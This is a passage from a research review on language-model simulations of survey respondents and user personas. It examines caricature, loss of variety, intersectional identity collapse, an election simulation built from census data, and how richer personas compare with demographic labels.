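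The next step tests individuation, which is whether the persona changes the text at all. Cheng and colleagues converted each comment into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They trained a classifier on 80% of the comments to separate the nonbinary person's health comments from the default person's, then tested it on the rest. If accuracy is near 50%, the two sets are indistinguishable, so the simulation can't be a caricature.

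Individuation alone is no fault, since real groups do differ. The last step therefore measures exaggeration. The researchers found the words that best separate the two comparison sets, averaged the embeddings of each set of words, and subtracted the topic average from the persona average. The result is an axis that runs from "about health" to "about being nonbinary". They then calculated how closely each set of comments aligns with this axis, using cosine similarity, and rescaled the result:

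exaggeration = (c(target) − c(default persona)) / (c(default topic) − c(default persona))

A score of 0 means the nonbinary person's comments are as much about health as anyone's. A score of 1 means they match what the model writes for a nonbinary person when given no topic. If the similarity were 0.0 for the target, −0.2 for the default persona and 0.3 for the default topic, the score would be 0.2 / 0.5, or 0.4.

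Cheng and colleagues tested 15 personas in two settings, the forum and an interview with questions from Pew surveys. The classifier did better than chance for every persona, and in the interviews it averaged above 95% accuracy for each one. On the forum, exaggeration was highest for the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas. In the interviews, the top five were the same except that the 80-year-old persona replaced the Black persona. The personas described only as a man or a woman had the lowest scores.

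Broad, uncontroversial topics led to the most exaggeration, especially health, followed by philosophy and religion. Exaggeration fell as the researchers gradually made the health topic more specific. An evaluator who needs health questions from simulated patients should therefore probably name a specific health problem instead of asking for "a question about health".

The score is limited because it only compares GPT-4's outputs with each other. If real members of a group do bring their identity into a subject, an accurate simulation will score as exaggerated. A low score also doesn't rule out stereotyping. The woman persona scored among the least caricatured, yet when GPT-4 was given no topic, it had a woman praise her new vacuum cleaner.

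### Comparing simulations with insiders and outsiders

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, collected answers from 3,200 participants in the United States, covering 16 identities defined by race, gender, race and gender together, age, or disability. Some participants answered as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers also instructed four models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 Chat and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored) to speak from the perspective of each identity.

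All nine questions took free-text answers, with 100 answers per group from each source. One asked what it is like to be a member of the group in American society. Others asked about politics, whether a message was toxic, or what the person thought of chatbots in therapy.

The researchers measured misportrayal in six ways, two based on shared words, two on embeddings and two on five-point ratings of the answers. For one of the embedding measures, they calculated each generated answer's distance to the closest group member's answer and to the closest outsider's imitation, then tested whether the average distances differed. The table shows the number of tests across the four models in which the persona's answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations.

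| Persona | Life in American society | Political opinions |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 of 24 | 15 of 48 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |
| Non-binary person | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |

On political questions, the answers from personas of women (26 of 48 tests) and Generation Z (27 of 48) were also closer to the outsiders' answers more than half the time. When GPT-4 answered as a person with impaired vision, for instance, its answer about immigration was mostly about being unable to see the crowds at the border. Toxicity and similar labelling tasks showed no such effect, because the personas hardly changed the answers.

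These counts measure how often a difference was statistically significant, not how large it was. The six measures also use the same answers, so the 23 significant results out of 24 are far from independent. Still, the pattern held across different measures and four models, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one metric.

The evidence of flattening is broader. For nearly every model, group and measure, the generated answers were less varied than the human ones. On the five-point ratings, 100 answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 typically covered only about three of the five points. Part of the difference from the human ratings could come from the scoring, because people rated their own answers while GPT-3.5 rated the models'. The measures based on words and embeddings don't have this problem, and they also show flattening.

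### Why simulators lose variety

Wang and colleagues attribute misportrayal to the training data. Online text rarely states its author's identity, so a passage containing the words "a blind person" may well have been written by someone sighted. A model trained on such text will associate the label with outsiders' descriptions. Wang and colleagues suggest that this affects White people because they seldom mention being White, and non-binary people because others discuss them so often. The explanation fits the results, but the study did not test it by changing the training data.

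They attribute flattening to the training objective, which rewards a model for assigning high probability to the text that actually comes next. This argument is weaker. Imagine that 70% of texts continue with one opinion and 30% with another. If the model gives the first opinion a probability of q, its average loss is

−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = 0.7. The objective therefore favours reproducing the split, and a model that always predicted the majority opinion would have an infinite loss. Sampling from a well-trained model should give a minority opinion about as often as it occurs in the training text, though not necessarily as often as it occurs in the group.

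Later training is a likelier cause. Developers usually follow this first stage with alignment training, which teaches a model to follow instructions, refuse some requests and give answers that raters prefer. Lyman, Hepner and colleagues (2025) explain in *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* that alignment training makes outputs less varied and their probabilities less faithful to the original training text, but also makes models better at adopting a persona. They compared aligned and unaligned versions of six open models, and neither kind was better for every purpose. An unaligned model may produce the variety an evaluator wants but fail to follow an instruction to answer as a 73-year-old nurse.

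Alignment doesn't fully explain this flattening. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models*, simulated populations with ten open models and gave them two tasks: choosing which of 88 colours goes best with a word, and judging which animals or US politicians are most alike. The aligned versions were usually at least as uniform as the unaligned ones, but on the colour task the unaligned versions also varied much less than people do. Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, whose developers had left moralising answers out of its training data, was also flat in the earlier study.

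The way an evaluator asks also affects how realistically simulated answers vary. According to Stanford University (2025), Nicole Meister and colleagues got more human-like variation when they asked a model to simulate 30 people's answers, or to state the likely distribution in words, than when they read off the probabilities the model assigned to each option. A simulator may therefore be able to describe a group's disagreement and still give the typical answer each time it plays a single member.

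### Remedies and acceptable uses

Wang and colleagues replaced labels such as "Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre, because authors' names often appear beside their text. This usually brought the generated answers for Black men and women closer to those of real Black men and women, but it helped less for White men and women.

They also raised GPT-4's temperature, a setting that makes its choice of words more random. At 1.4 the text became incoherent, and it still matched human variety on only one of four measures, the share of unusual words and phrases, which incoherent text increases anyway. Murthy and colleagues similarly found that adding unrelated, randomly shuffled text to the prompt increased variety more than personas or temperature did, but not enough to match human variety.

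Wang and colleagues found that demographic labels were unnecessary for evaluators who only want a wide range of inputs and make no claim about any group. With every model, some other kind of persona gave at least as much coverage as demographic labels, usually short random biographies that mention things like a cat and a favourite meal. For Wizard Vicuna, astrological signs and personality types worked well.

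They accept simulated participants in pilot studies, as a supplement to human participants, and in studies that would otherwise cost too much or expose people to distressing material. They are most reluctant to use them to study what it is like to belong to a group, because only members can answer that. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* similarly accepts models for role-play and quick tests of hypotheses, if researchers validate the output against human data.

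### Newer models and larger surveys

The models in these studies date mostly from 2023. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models on ten questions from the US General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries. For the questions with answers on an ordered scale (three of the US questions and all of the international ones), they calculated η² (eta-squared), the share of the variation in answers that group membership explains. It is 0 if knowing a person's group doesn't help predict their answer and 1 if the group determines the answer.

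Political views explain about 10% of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but they explained 60% to 69% in the simulations. For confidence in banks, they explain 1.5% of the variation among real respondents and up to 67% in the simulations. The share of real respondents with "a great deal" of confidence in banks ranges only from 13% to 24% across the political spectrum, so the simulations greatly exaggerate the political divide.

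Chen and colleagues call this the opposite of flattening, meaning that models don't blur the differences *between* groups. But η² also rises when answers vary too little *within* groups, so a high value can reflect caricature, flattening or both. For example, if two equally sized groups average 2.4 and 2.6 on a scale, and answers within each group have a standard deviation of 1, η² is about 1%. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.1 without changing the averages raises η² to 50%.

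A separate comparison of the gaps between groups also showed caricature. When Sonnet was asked for single answers, the median gap between the highest and lowest group was 2.3 times the real gap in the US survey and 2.5 times in the international survey. In the international survey, 28% of comparisons showed a gap of at least 25 percentage points where the real gap was 10 or less.

Two features of the design probably inflate these figures. First, the prompt asked the model to predict how a specific person would answer. If 55% of conservatives and 45% of liberals agree with a statement, the best guess is yes for every conservative and no for every liberal, so a perfectly informed guesser would turn a 10-point gap into a 100-point one. However, the index remained positive when the prompt asked for probabilities instead. Second, the simulated figures come from about 100 people per question, while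 the human figures come from the full surveys. With 100 people in seven political categories, chance alone gives an η² of around 6%. Chance could therefore explain much of a typical excess, which was 3 to 10 percentage points for most models in the US survey, but not a jump from 1.5% to 67%.

Sonnet exaggerated more than the smaller Haiku, so greater capability did not help. When the prompt asked for probabilities, simulated and real totals in the US survey were nearly identical, so a check of the overall results would not have revealed the exaggeration. A simple table of what people with the same demographics usually say predicted individual answers correctly 58.9% of the time in the US survey, and no model did better. In the international survey, the table was right 38.8% of the time and the best model 27.7%.

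*Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) tested whether personas improve on no persona at all, using 31 questions and over 70,000 pairs of a US respondent and a question. Adding eight attributes changed Llama 2 13B's accuracy from 37.0% to 36.6% and Qwen3 4B's from 39.1% to 39.8%, and neither change was statistically significant. Random guessing would have scored 27.3%. The largest shifts were mostly in groups with few respondents, where chance also has the most influence. Both models were more accurate for White than for Black respondents, with or without personas. These models are small, and Llama 2 is old, so the result is weak evidence of what the best simulators can do. But it shows why a test of personas should include a run without them.

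Simulated respondents may also judge some groups less accurately than others. *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates* (Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues, presented at ICML 2026) compared how 193 people and five open models rated 50 groups that combine several identities. The models rated groups such as Black, gay and transgender women more negatively than people did, and groups such as White heterosexual men more positively. The average distance between human and model ratings was 1.5 to 2 times a baseline for variation within the human data. For every model, the ratio comparing how faithful the ratings were across groups was below four fifths on disability, race, nationality, language and socio-economic status.

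Models seem to do the reverse when they write *as* members of minorities. In *A Tale of Two Identities*, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) collected self-descriptions from 126 people and had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 write 1,512 matching personas. The generated texts were more positive than the human ones, especially for minorities, and full of words like "heritage" and "resilience". Hispanic personas mentioned their *abuela*, and Asian personas mentioned kimchi. The human participants, whatever their ethnicity, wrote mainly about people, work and family. Racial markers remained prominent in the generated texts even when the prompt also gave age, gender, occupation, nationality and relationship status.

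The comparison is slightly unfair because the models' prompts stated a race, which made the models more likely to mention it, while the participants were only asked to describe themselves. But most evaluators write persona prompts this way. Variety also fell more for Asian personas than for White ones. With only race in the prompt, a measure of the average difference in meaning between texts was 1.11 for Asian personas and 1.68 for White ones, compared with 1.86 and 1.92 for the real participants.

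### An election simulated from a census

Elections allow a harder test, because official results show how the real population behaved. In *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation*, Kang (2026) built Dynamo-K, which draws 5,000 simulated voters from South Korean census records. Their age, sex, province, education and marital status match the census to within 1.5 percentage points. Kang added political orientations from survey data, had language models cast the votes, and compared the totals with the certified results of six elections.

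The 2025 presidential election shows how little the census match guarantees. Two simulators voted on behalf of the same kind of population:

| Candidate | Qwen3 | EXAONE 4.0 | Certified result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee Jae-myung (progressive) | 61.3% | 41.6% | 49.4% |
| Kim Moon-soo (conservative) | 38.7% | 58.4% | 41.2% |
| Lee Jun-seok | not offered | not offered | 8.3% |

The missing third candidate distorts both columns. Lee Jae-myung won about 54.5% of the votes that went to the two main candidates, so Qwen3 was roughly 7 points too high and EXAONE 13 points too low. The simulators differed by almost 20 points even though they used the same demographics, and no improvement to the census data could have helped Kang decide which to believe.

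The largest bias was among moderates, whom Kang set at 48% of voters. In early tests, 97% of them voted for the progressive candidate. Kang then rewrote the prompts to say, among other things, that moderates had voted for both sides in the past and were about equally likely to choose either. Across five elections and two simulators, an average of 59% of moderates voted progressive with this version, compared with 82% with a prompt that gave only demographics. The average error in the candidates' vote shares fell from 36.8 to 7.1 points, but the new prompt more or less tells moderates how to vote. Each version picked the right winner in 7 of 10 cases, so judging them by winners alone would have made them look equally good.

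Dynamo-K both exaggerates and understates differences between groups. In the 2022 presidential election, exit polls found that support for the conservative candidate among voters in their twenties was 24.9 points higher for men than for women. The two best simulations showed a gap of 6 to 7 points, even though Qwen3's national vote shares were off by only 2.1 points on average. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found gaps that were too large. The results may differ because simulators rely heavily on whatever the prompt stresses. Kang's prompts told simulated voters to stay true to their political orientation, which may have reduced the effect of gender.

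The simulations also made differences between regions too small. In the 2020 and 2024 parliamentary elections, they underestimated the winning party by around 30 points in its stronghold of South Jeolla. Some of this was composition error. Kang had reclassified many progressives and conservatives as moderates to match national polls, which left 36% of simulated voters in the Jeolla region as progressives, compared with 56% in the original survey. The region's simulated voters therefore matched the census but had the wrong mix of political ideologies, the attribute that mattered most for voting.

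Minority choices can nearly vanish. In 2017 the centrist Ahn Cheol-soo won 21.4% of the vote, but only 0.9% of Qwen3's simulated voters chose him. Their reasoning mentioned him in 10.6% of cases, but most of those voters chose someone else. EXAONE also gave him 0.9%, but its voters hardly ever mentioned him, and nearly all who did voted for him. Kang then listed Ahn first, described his policies in more detail and presented the election as a three-way race. Ahn's share with Qwen3 rose to 18.8%. The new text used only facts that were public before the vote, but Kang already knew which candidate the simulation had undercounted. An evaluator without a real result to compare with wouldn't know what to rewrite.

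### The right average without the harmful cases

Flattening matters most when harm occurs with unusual users. Suppose a chatbot's advice about medicines becomes dangerous if the user leaves out five or more relevant details, such as other prescriptions. Here are 100 real users from one group and 100 simulated ones.

| Details left out | Real users | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0 |
| 1 | 30 | 25 |
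| 2 | 20 | 50 |
| 3 | 0 | 25 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 8 | 10 | 0 |
| **Average** | **2.0** | **2.0** |
| **Dangerous answers** | **20%** | **0%** |

The simulated group matches the real average exactly, so it would pass a validation study that compared only averages. But the standard deviation is about 2.4 details among real users and 0.7 among simulated ones, so no simulated user reaches the point where the chatbot fails.

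If the failure rate rose by the same amount with each missing detail, say 5 percentage points, both groups would have a failure rate of 10% and the lost variety would not distort the result. It does distort the result when the failure rate jumps at a threshold, and thresholds are common in safety testing. Running 10,000 more simulated users of the same kind would only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong answer. Reweighting would fail too, because no simulated user leaves out eight details and so none can be given more weight. Raking can't fill an empty cell for the same reason.

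## What happens when a persona combines several identities

Most personas belong to several groups at once, and microsimulation is used largely to get those combinations right. Correct combinations make no difference if the simulator acts on only one attribute of each persona. In the earlier example of a chatbot that fails most often with older non-graduates, the total failure rate was 16% with the correct table of age and education but 14% with the table that treated them as independent. Suppose the simulator ignores education and makes every older persona behave like the average older person, for whom the chatbot fails 25% of the time. Both tables then give a total of 16%, but older graduates appear to have a failure rate of 25% when the true rate is 10%.

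Few studies have tested personas that combine several identities. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark for simulated survey answers, covers only one attribute at a time, because real samples of people who share several attributes are small and noisy. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, tested combinations directly. They used 15 waves of the American Trends Panel, Pew's standing panel of US adults, from 2017 to 2021. Each wave had 67 to 128 closed questions.

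Rennard and Xypolopoulos defined groups by up to three of seven attributes: age, gender, race, income, education, party and religion. They calculated the real distribution of answers for every group with at least 20 respondents, which gave 31 groups with one attribute, 405 with two and 1,355 with three. They then asked eight models to divide 1,000 imaginary members of each group among the answer options. Including checks, the study has 21 million simulated distributions.

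### Steering and bias

The analysis needs two quantities for each group and question:

steering = the group's distribution − the population's distribution

bias = the group's simulated distribution − its real distribution

On one question, 34% of Americans worried a lot about paying their bills, 40% worried a little and 26% did not worry at all. Among people earning $100,000 or more, the shares were 12%, 43% and 45%. The steering for high earners is therefore −22, +3 and +19 percentage points, a total variation distance of 0.22. If the shares among a model's simulated high earners were 5%, 30% and 65%, the model's bias would be −7, −13 and +20 percentage points.

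A model's steering is also measured, from its own simulation of an average American. On this question, GPT-4o mini shifted high earners' answers in roughly the right direction but 2.5 times too far, with a distance of 0.55. On a question about worries over jobs, real Hispanic respondents were 0.23 from the population, but GPT-4o mini gave simulated Hispanic respondents exactly the same answers as its average American.

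### One identity or two

The errors in a model's answers for Black Republicans can reveal whether it used both identities, which the answers alone don't. Suppose its answers for Black people overstate support for the first option by 10 points and understate the second by 10, while its answers for Republicans overstate the second by 10 and understate the third by 10. If the model uses both identities and real opinions combine by simple addition, the errors should also add, so its answers for Black Republicans should overstate the first option by 10 points and understate the third by 10. If it uses only race, it should repeat the error it makes for Black people.

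Rennard and Xypolopoulos used cosine similarity to compare the direction of each pair's combined bias with the sum of the two single biases and with whichever single bias matched it better. They did this for every pair of identities and every question. For GPT-4o mini, a single bias was a closer match than the sum in 78.4% of the comparisons.

That rate means little without calibration. The single biases get two chances to win against one for the sum, and when both point in nearly the same direction, random variation between runs can decide the result. The researchers therefore created artificial pairs with a known answer and added noise taken from repeated runs of the same model. When the truth was exactly additive, a single bias still won 40.3% of the time. When the truth was complete collapse onto one identity, it won 84.3%, because noise sometimes favoured the sum. The collapse index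 places the observed rate between these two endpoints:

(78.4 − 40.3) / (84.3 − 40.3) = 0.87

An index of 0 means perfect addition and 1 means complete collapse. The table shows the index with endpoints based on each model's own noise, which changes GPT-4o mini's figure slightly.

| Model | Single bias wins, two identities | Collapse index | Full sum wins, three identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.1% | 0.90 | 8.9% |
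| Claude Sonnet 5 | 77.8% | 0.83 | 8.6% |
| GPT-4o | 77.6% | 0.86 | not tested |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.9% | 0.85 | 8.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.4% | 0.86 | 7.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 81.2% | 0.90 | 8.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 75.3% | 0.84 | 9.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | 0.95 | 10.0% |

For personas with three identities, the sum of all three biases is compared with every single bias and every pair. The full sum would win 67.2% of these comparisons if the model were perfectly additive and 6.6% if it were fully collapsed. The observed rate is 8% to 10%, which is very close to collapse.

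A model would score high on the index if it dropped one identity, but also if it relied heavily on one and slightly on the other, so an index of 0.87 doesn't mean that the model drops an identity in 87% of cases.

The contest has a flaw, which Rennard and Xypolopoulos correct in a second version. Models make some errors for everyone, whatever the persona, and adding two single biases counts those errors twice. The correct prediction for an additive model is

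bias(A and B) = bias(A) + bias(B) − bias(population)

The correction matters in principle because the shared error is nearly as large as the pair's total bias, but in practice it changes the observed rates and the endpoints together. GPT-4o mini's index falls to 0.80, the lowest of the models, and the highest is 0.95.

### Real opinions nearly add up

The comparison would be unfair if real opinions did not combine by addition either, so Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested this on each pair of identities with at least 100 real respondents. They found the two weights that best reproduce the pair's steering from the steering of each identity alone. The median was 0.95 for both weights, close to the 1 that perfect addition would give. Real groups with more identities were also more distinctive. After correction for sampling noise, their squared distance from the population was 2.5 times as large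 with three identities as with one.

The same calculation on the models' biases gave a median total weight between 0.91 and 1.03, about the weight of one identity, and one of the two identities typically received 88% of it. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the human weights describe steering and the models' weights describe bias. A model that combined identities perfectly but made the same large error for everybody could also have a total not far above 1. Such a shared error is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since GPT-4o mini's total was still 1.02 where its biases for the two separate identities had least in common.

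A fairer comparison uses steering for both real respondents and the model. Among real respondents, the sum beat the better single identity in 44.4% of contests. Sampling noise would limit perfectly additive groups of the same size to 49.3%. On the same groups and questions, GPT-4o mini's sum won 9.3% of contests, and the limit for an equally noisy but perfectly additive model was 29.7%. Real groups reached about 90% of their limit, compared with about 31% for the model.

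Health research also finds that group differences are often mostly additive. In *Socioeconomic differences in body mass index in Spain*, the separate effects of each attribute explain 86% of the variation between groups, and interactions explain the other 14%. But a high additive percentage can hide a strong interaction in a single group. *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity* gives the example of 384 groups of which all but one are additive. An evaluator with a particular reason to expect an interaction in a group should look at that group directly.

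### Models tend to drop race and religion

Models kept the identity that moved real opinion further in 53% to 58% of cases, only slightly more than the 50% to 52% expected by chance. Collapse would do less damage if they kept that identity more often.

Race and religion are the strongest influences on people's real answers in most of the surveys, but models kept race 9.5 percentage points and religion 5 points less often than the human data warranted. They kept gender, one of the weakest influences, 12.5 points too often. They kept race too rarely on all 15 topics, including in the survey wave about racial issues. GPT-4o mini mostly dropped minority identities, keeping Black, Hispanic, Asian, atheist and Jewish identities 19 to 23 points too rarely and White identity 16 points too often.

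In Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, the shortfall for race probably comes from the original training text rather than from alignment training, which teaches models to be careful about sensitive attributes. Llama's shortfall was already 10.8 points before alignment training, which changed it by only 0.6 points. A smaller test on Mistral gave a similar result. Outside researchers cannot run the same comparison on OpenAI's or Anthropic's closed models.

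Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, found related errors with a different method. They gave eleven open models a real person's demographic details and eight of that person's earlier survey answers, and had them predict further answers. In a Pew survey on economic inequality, the median model preserved none of the typical difference in attitudes between religious groups. Roman Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the government is not responsible for providing adequate retirement income, but seven of the eleven models predicted the reverse. In the predictions for another survey, differences by ethnic origin almost disappeared. A simple statistical model fitted to human answers recovered roughly half to two thirds of these religious and ethnic differences, so the inputs contained usable information about them.

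*Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) tested eight attributes one at a time with GPT-4.1 mini, and only party and ideology substantially reproduced the structure of the human groups. However, the study drew each persona's attributes independently, so its simulated Republicans, unlike real ones, had the same mix of ages, races and incomes as everyone else. This could partly explain why the other attributes failed.

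### Newer models and other prompts

GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, the newest models that Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested, were run on two of the 15 waves. GPT-5.5's errors were 34% to 38% smaller than GPT-4o mini's on the same questions, but it collapsed just as often. It was slightly less likely to drop race, while Claude Sonnet 5 was no better than older models. The result may not hold for models released since, but the lack of any trend across these eight models gives little reason to expect that greater capability alone will help.

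Different ways of asking did not help either. The researchers had some models play one person at a time and read the answer probabilities directly from others. A single bias still won between 75% and 83% of contests for every model and method. Changing the role described in the prompt changed the rate by at most about two points. For GPT-4o mini, the rate went from 79.4% to 79.5% with an instruction to take both identities into account, and to 79.0% with step-by-step reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 got worse, rising from 79.7% to 83.1% with the instruction and 85.5% with reasoning.

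When the researchers reversed the order of the attributes, Gemma 2 kept the same identity in 76% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 88%, so the order did not explain which identity each model kept.

All this evidence comes from Americans answering closed questions in English. The questions date from 2017 to 2021 and the prompts gave no date, so some of the models' absolute error may reflect real changes in opinion. The study also measures opinions, and it is unknown whether the same collapse occurs in conversation or whether real conduct combines additively. For example, an older person who is new to a language might have trouble with a chatbot in ways that neither attribute alone would predict.

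### Noise floors and null baselines

A perfect simulator would not score zero error on a small group, because the survey's own figure for that group is uncertain. For n respondents, the expected total variation distance between the survey's figures and the group's true distribution is approximately

½ · √(2 / (πn)) · Σ √(p(1 − p))

where p is the true share choosing each option and the sum runs over the options. With four equally popular options, it is 0.15 for 20 people and 0.07 for 100. Rennard and Xypolopoulos also measured the noise by splitting each real group into random halves and comparing them.

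| Identities | Distance between two halves of the real group | GPT-4o mini's error |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.079 | 0.212 |
| Two | 0.120 | 0.238 |
| Three | 0.147 | 0.269 |

The model's error seems to grow with each added identity, but so does the noise in the human data. An auditor who left out the middle column could wrongly conclude that the model gets worse as personas become more specific.

Similarity measures also need a baseline, because most of the similarity comes from the error that the model makes for everyone. The sum of two biases had a median cosine similarity of 0.94 with the pair's bias, but this is weak evidence that biases add, since the better single bias scored 0.96 and the bias for a random, unrelated identity scored 0.84.

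An audit that uses the wrong baseline can also report an intersectional bias where there is none. In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) studied how models judge people described to them. Suppose a model rates women 3 points higher on anxiety and Muslims 4 points higher on depression. If the two effects simply add, a Muslim woman is 5 points from the reference, by Pythagoras. Many audits would report an intersectional bias because this is further than either identity alone. In 150 artificial datasets with no interactions, this criterion flagged an average of 66.1 out of 738 subgroups. A test against the additive prediction flagged an average of 0.09, though it made more false findings when answers were rounded to a questionnaire scale.

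When Rahul and colleagues applied the additive test to 13 open models, it flagged only 3% of subgroups. This doesn't contradict the collapse result, because all their personas had six attributes and the test never compared a combination with a prompt that gave one attribute alone. A model that gave every attribute less weight when it was combined with others could still look additive.

Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, measured how far real respondents were from the nearest simulated one across 100 answers, relative to the distance between real respondents. A second human sample, used as the baseline, scores 1.00. For groups defined by up to eight attributes, six models scored between 1.20 and 1.37. Drawing each answer independently from the group's real answers scored 1.16 in one survey and 1.25 in the other, better than any of the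 models, but this method used human data that the models did not have.

### What this means for small groups

Even a small sample of real people can be informative about the hard-to-survey groups for which simulated personas are most appealing. A single wave of a large US panel contains only about 30 Black Republicans. By the formula above, their answers to a question with four equally popular options would be about 0.13 from the truth on average. A model can simulate a thousand such people for almost nothing, but GPT-4o mini's average error for two identities was 0.238. Part of that error is noise in the human data, and simulating more respondents would not reduce the rest.

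Researchers disagree about whether rare combinations of identities are harder to simulate than common ones. In an unfinished draft, *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) argue that models do much worse for groups such as Black Republicans. However, their table for GPT-3.5 gives a mean error of 0.269 for Black Republicans and 0.295 for all Republicans, which suggests that the model simulates Republicans in general poorly. Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that rare groups were no harder to simulate once they had removed sampling noise. GPT-4o mini's error for Republican atheists was 0.277, but 0.099 of that was noise, and the remaining 0.178 was below the average for typical groups. Rarity is therefore a poor guide to which simulated groups an evaluator can trust.

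Adding up a model's own results for single identities doesn't solve the problem. It raised GPT-4o mini's error slightly, from 0.238 to 0.247, because those results were already wrong. Adding up real respondents' results for single identities reduced the error to 0.062. That figure understates the error because the same respondents appear in the single groups and in the pair, but the error was still only 0.106 when the researchers used separate halves of the sample.

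An evaluator with a modest survey can calculate an additive estimate by hand. If 50% of the population, 60% of Black respondents and 30% of Republicans support a policy, the estimate for Black Republicans is 50 + 10 − 20, or 40%. A simulated group should at least be more accurate than this estimate, which needs no simulator. Multilevel regression and poststratification, the standard survey method for small groups, builds on the same idea but adjusts the estimate where the data depart from addition.

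Evaluators testing a chatbot's conduct seldom have survey responses to tally, but they can run the personas with each attribute alone and then with the attributes combined. If the results for "Black women over 65" are indistinguishable from those for "people over 65", the simulator may have ignored race and gender, or race and gender may not affect this task. Evaluators can find out which only by testing with real users from the group, and until then they should not report the combination as a group the test has covered.

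## Whether richer or reweighted personas represent people better

Simulators still collapsed onto one identity when instructed to take every identity into account, so many researchers have tried changing the persona instead. They argue that demographic labels give too little detail. "Black Republican" fits many different people, and a simulator given only that label may fall back on a stereotype. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) lists the belief that richer descriptions make simulations more faithful among the assumptions that persona research relies on but rarely states. Researchers can test this belief by checking whether richer personas predict real people's answers better than labels alone do, including on questions that weren't used to build the personas.

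### Life stories written by a model

Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024), in *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, gave the simulator a life story. Their method, Anthology, collects about 10,000 first-person stories by prompting a language model with the open-ended request "Tell me about yourself". They used models without alignment training because aligned models gave short, evasive answers.

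A story may not mention the narrator's age or income, so the researchers had the model answer a survey's demographic questions several times in character. The answers give each story a probability for every age group, income band and so on. The match between a story and a real respondent is the product of the story's probabilities for that respondent's attributes. If a narrator is over 65 with probability 0.8 and a woman with probability 0.9, the match with a woman over 65 is 0.72. The researchers give each respondent the best-matching story, even if several respondents share it, and add the respondent's true attributes to the text.

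The test used three Pew surveys, with six to eight questions from each. The table shows the Wasserstein distance between simulated and real answers, which is the smallest average distance the simulated answers would have to move along the scale to match the real distribution. The demographic rows give results for the better of two prompts that only listed attributes.

| | Food and medicine | Politics | AI and human enhancement |
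|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, demographics alone | 0.238 | 0.348 | 0.296 |
| Llama 3 70B, matched life stories | 0.227 | 0.313 | 0.288 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, demographics alone | 0.260 | 0.359 | 0.237 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, matched life stories | 0.247 | 0.392 | 0.320 |
| Two random halves of the real sample | 0.057 | 0.091 | 0.081 |

The matching used no survey answers, so all three surveys count as external validation. With Llama, the stories closed only 4% to 14% of the gap between demographics alone and the human half-samples. With Mixtral, they did worse than demographics alone on two of the three surveys. When the model instead wrote each story to fit a given respondent's demographics, the stories beat demographics alone on two surveys with Mixtral and on none with Llama.

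The paper's abstract reports much larger improvements, of up to 18% and 27%, but those figures match a different comparison, between careful and random matching. With randomly assigned stories, Llama's distance on the food and medicine survey was 0.270, worse than with no story, so a life story from the wrong sort of person can do harm. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) extends the stories into long interview transcripts and has a language model review the answers, because a single prompt could not reliably produce long stories.

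### Personas from real posts

Anthology's narrators are fictional, but Rahimzadeh, Moosavi Monazzah and colleagues (2025) based theirs in *SYNTHIA* on real users of the social network Bluesky. They kept users with between 100 and 1,000 posts over two years, sampled about 3,000 of them, and had Google's Gemma 3 27B turn each user's posts into a first-person life story. They then used Anthology's procedure to match the stories to respondents in two of the same Pew surveys.

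Averaged over nine combinations of models, Synthia tied with Anthology on food and medicine, at 0.35, and did better on AI, at 0.38 against 0.43. The test had no demographics-only prompt, so it can't show whether real posts work better than a list of demographic labels. That is a serious omission because Anthology gained so little over labels.

The better evidence for Synthia concerns coherence. A language model judge found contradictions in 63% of Anthology's life stories, 18% of Synthia's and 4% of a set of personas written by people, although it agreed with human annotators only 69% of the time. Rahimzadeh and colleagues also split the stories into individual claims and checked each against the posts. The share of supported claims rose from 58% for stories based on fewer than 20 posts to 75% for those based on more than 200, so about a quarter of the claims in even the best-documented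 personas were unsupported or contradicted by the posts.

### Selecting personas to match a population

In *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation*, Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025) also worked from real posts, taken from blogs, Reddit and Twitter, and derived over 160,000 short persona descriptions from them. They mainly added a way to choose among these descriptions.

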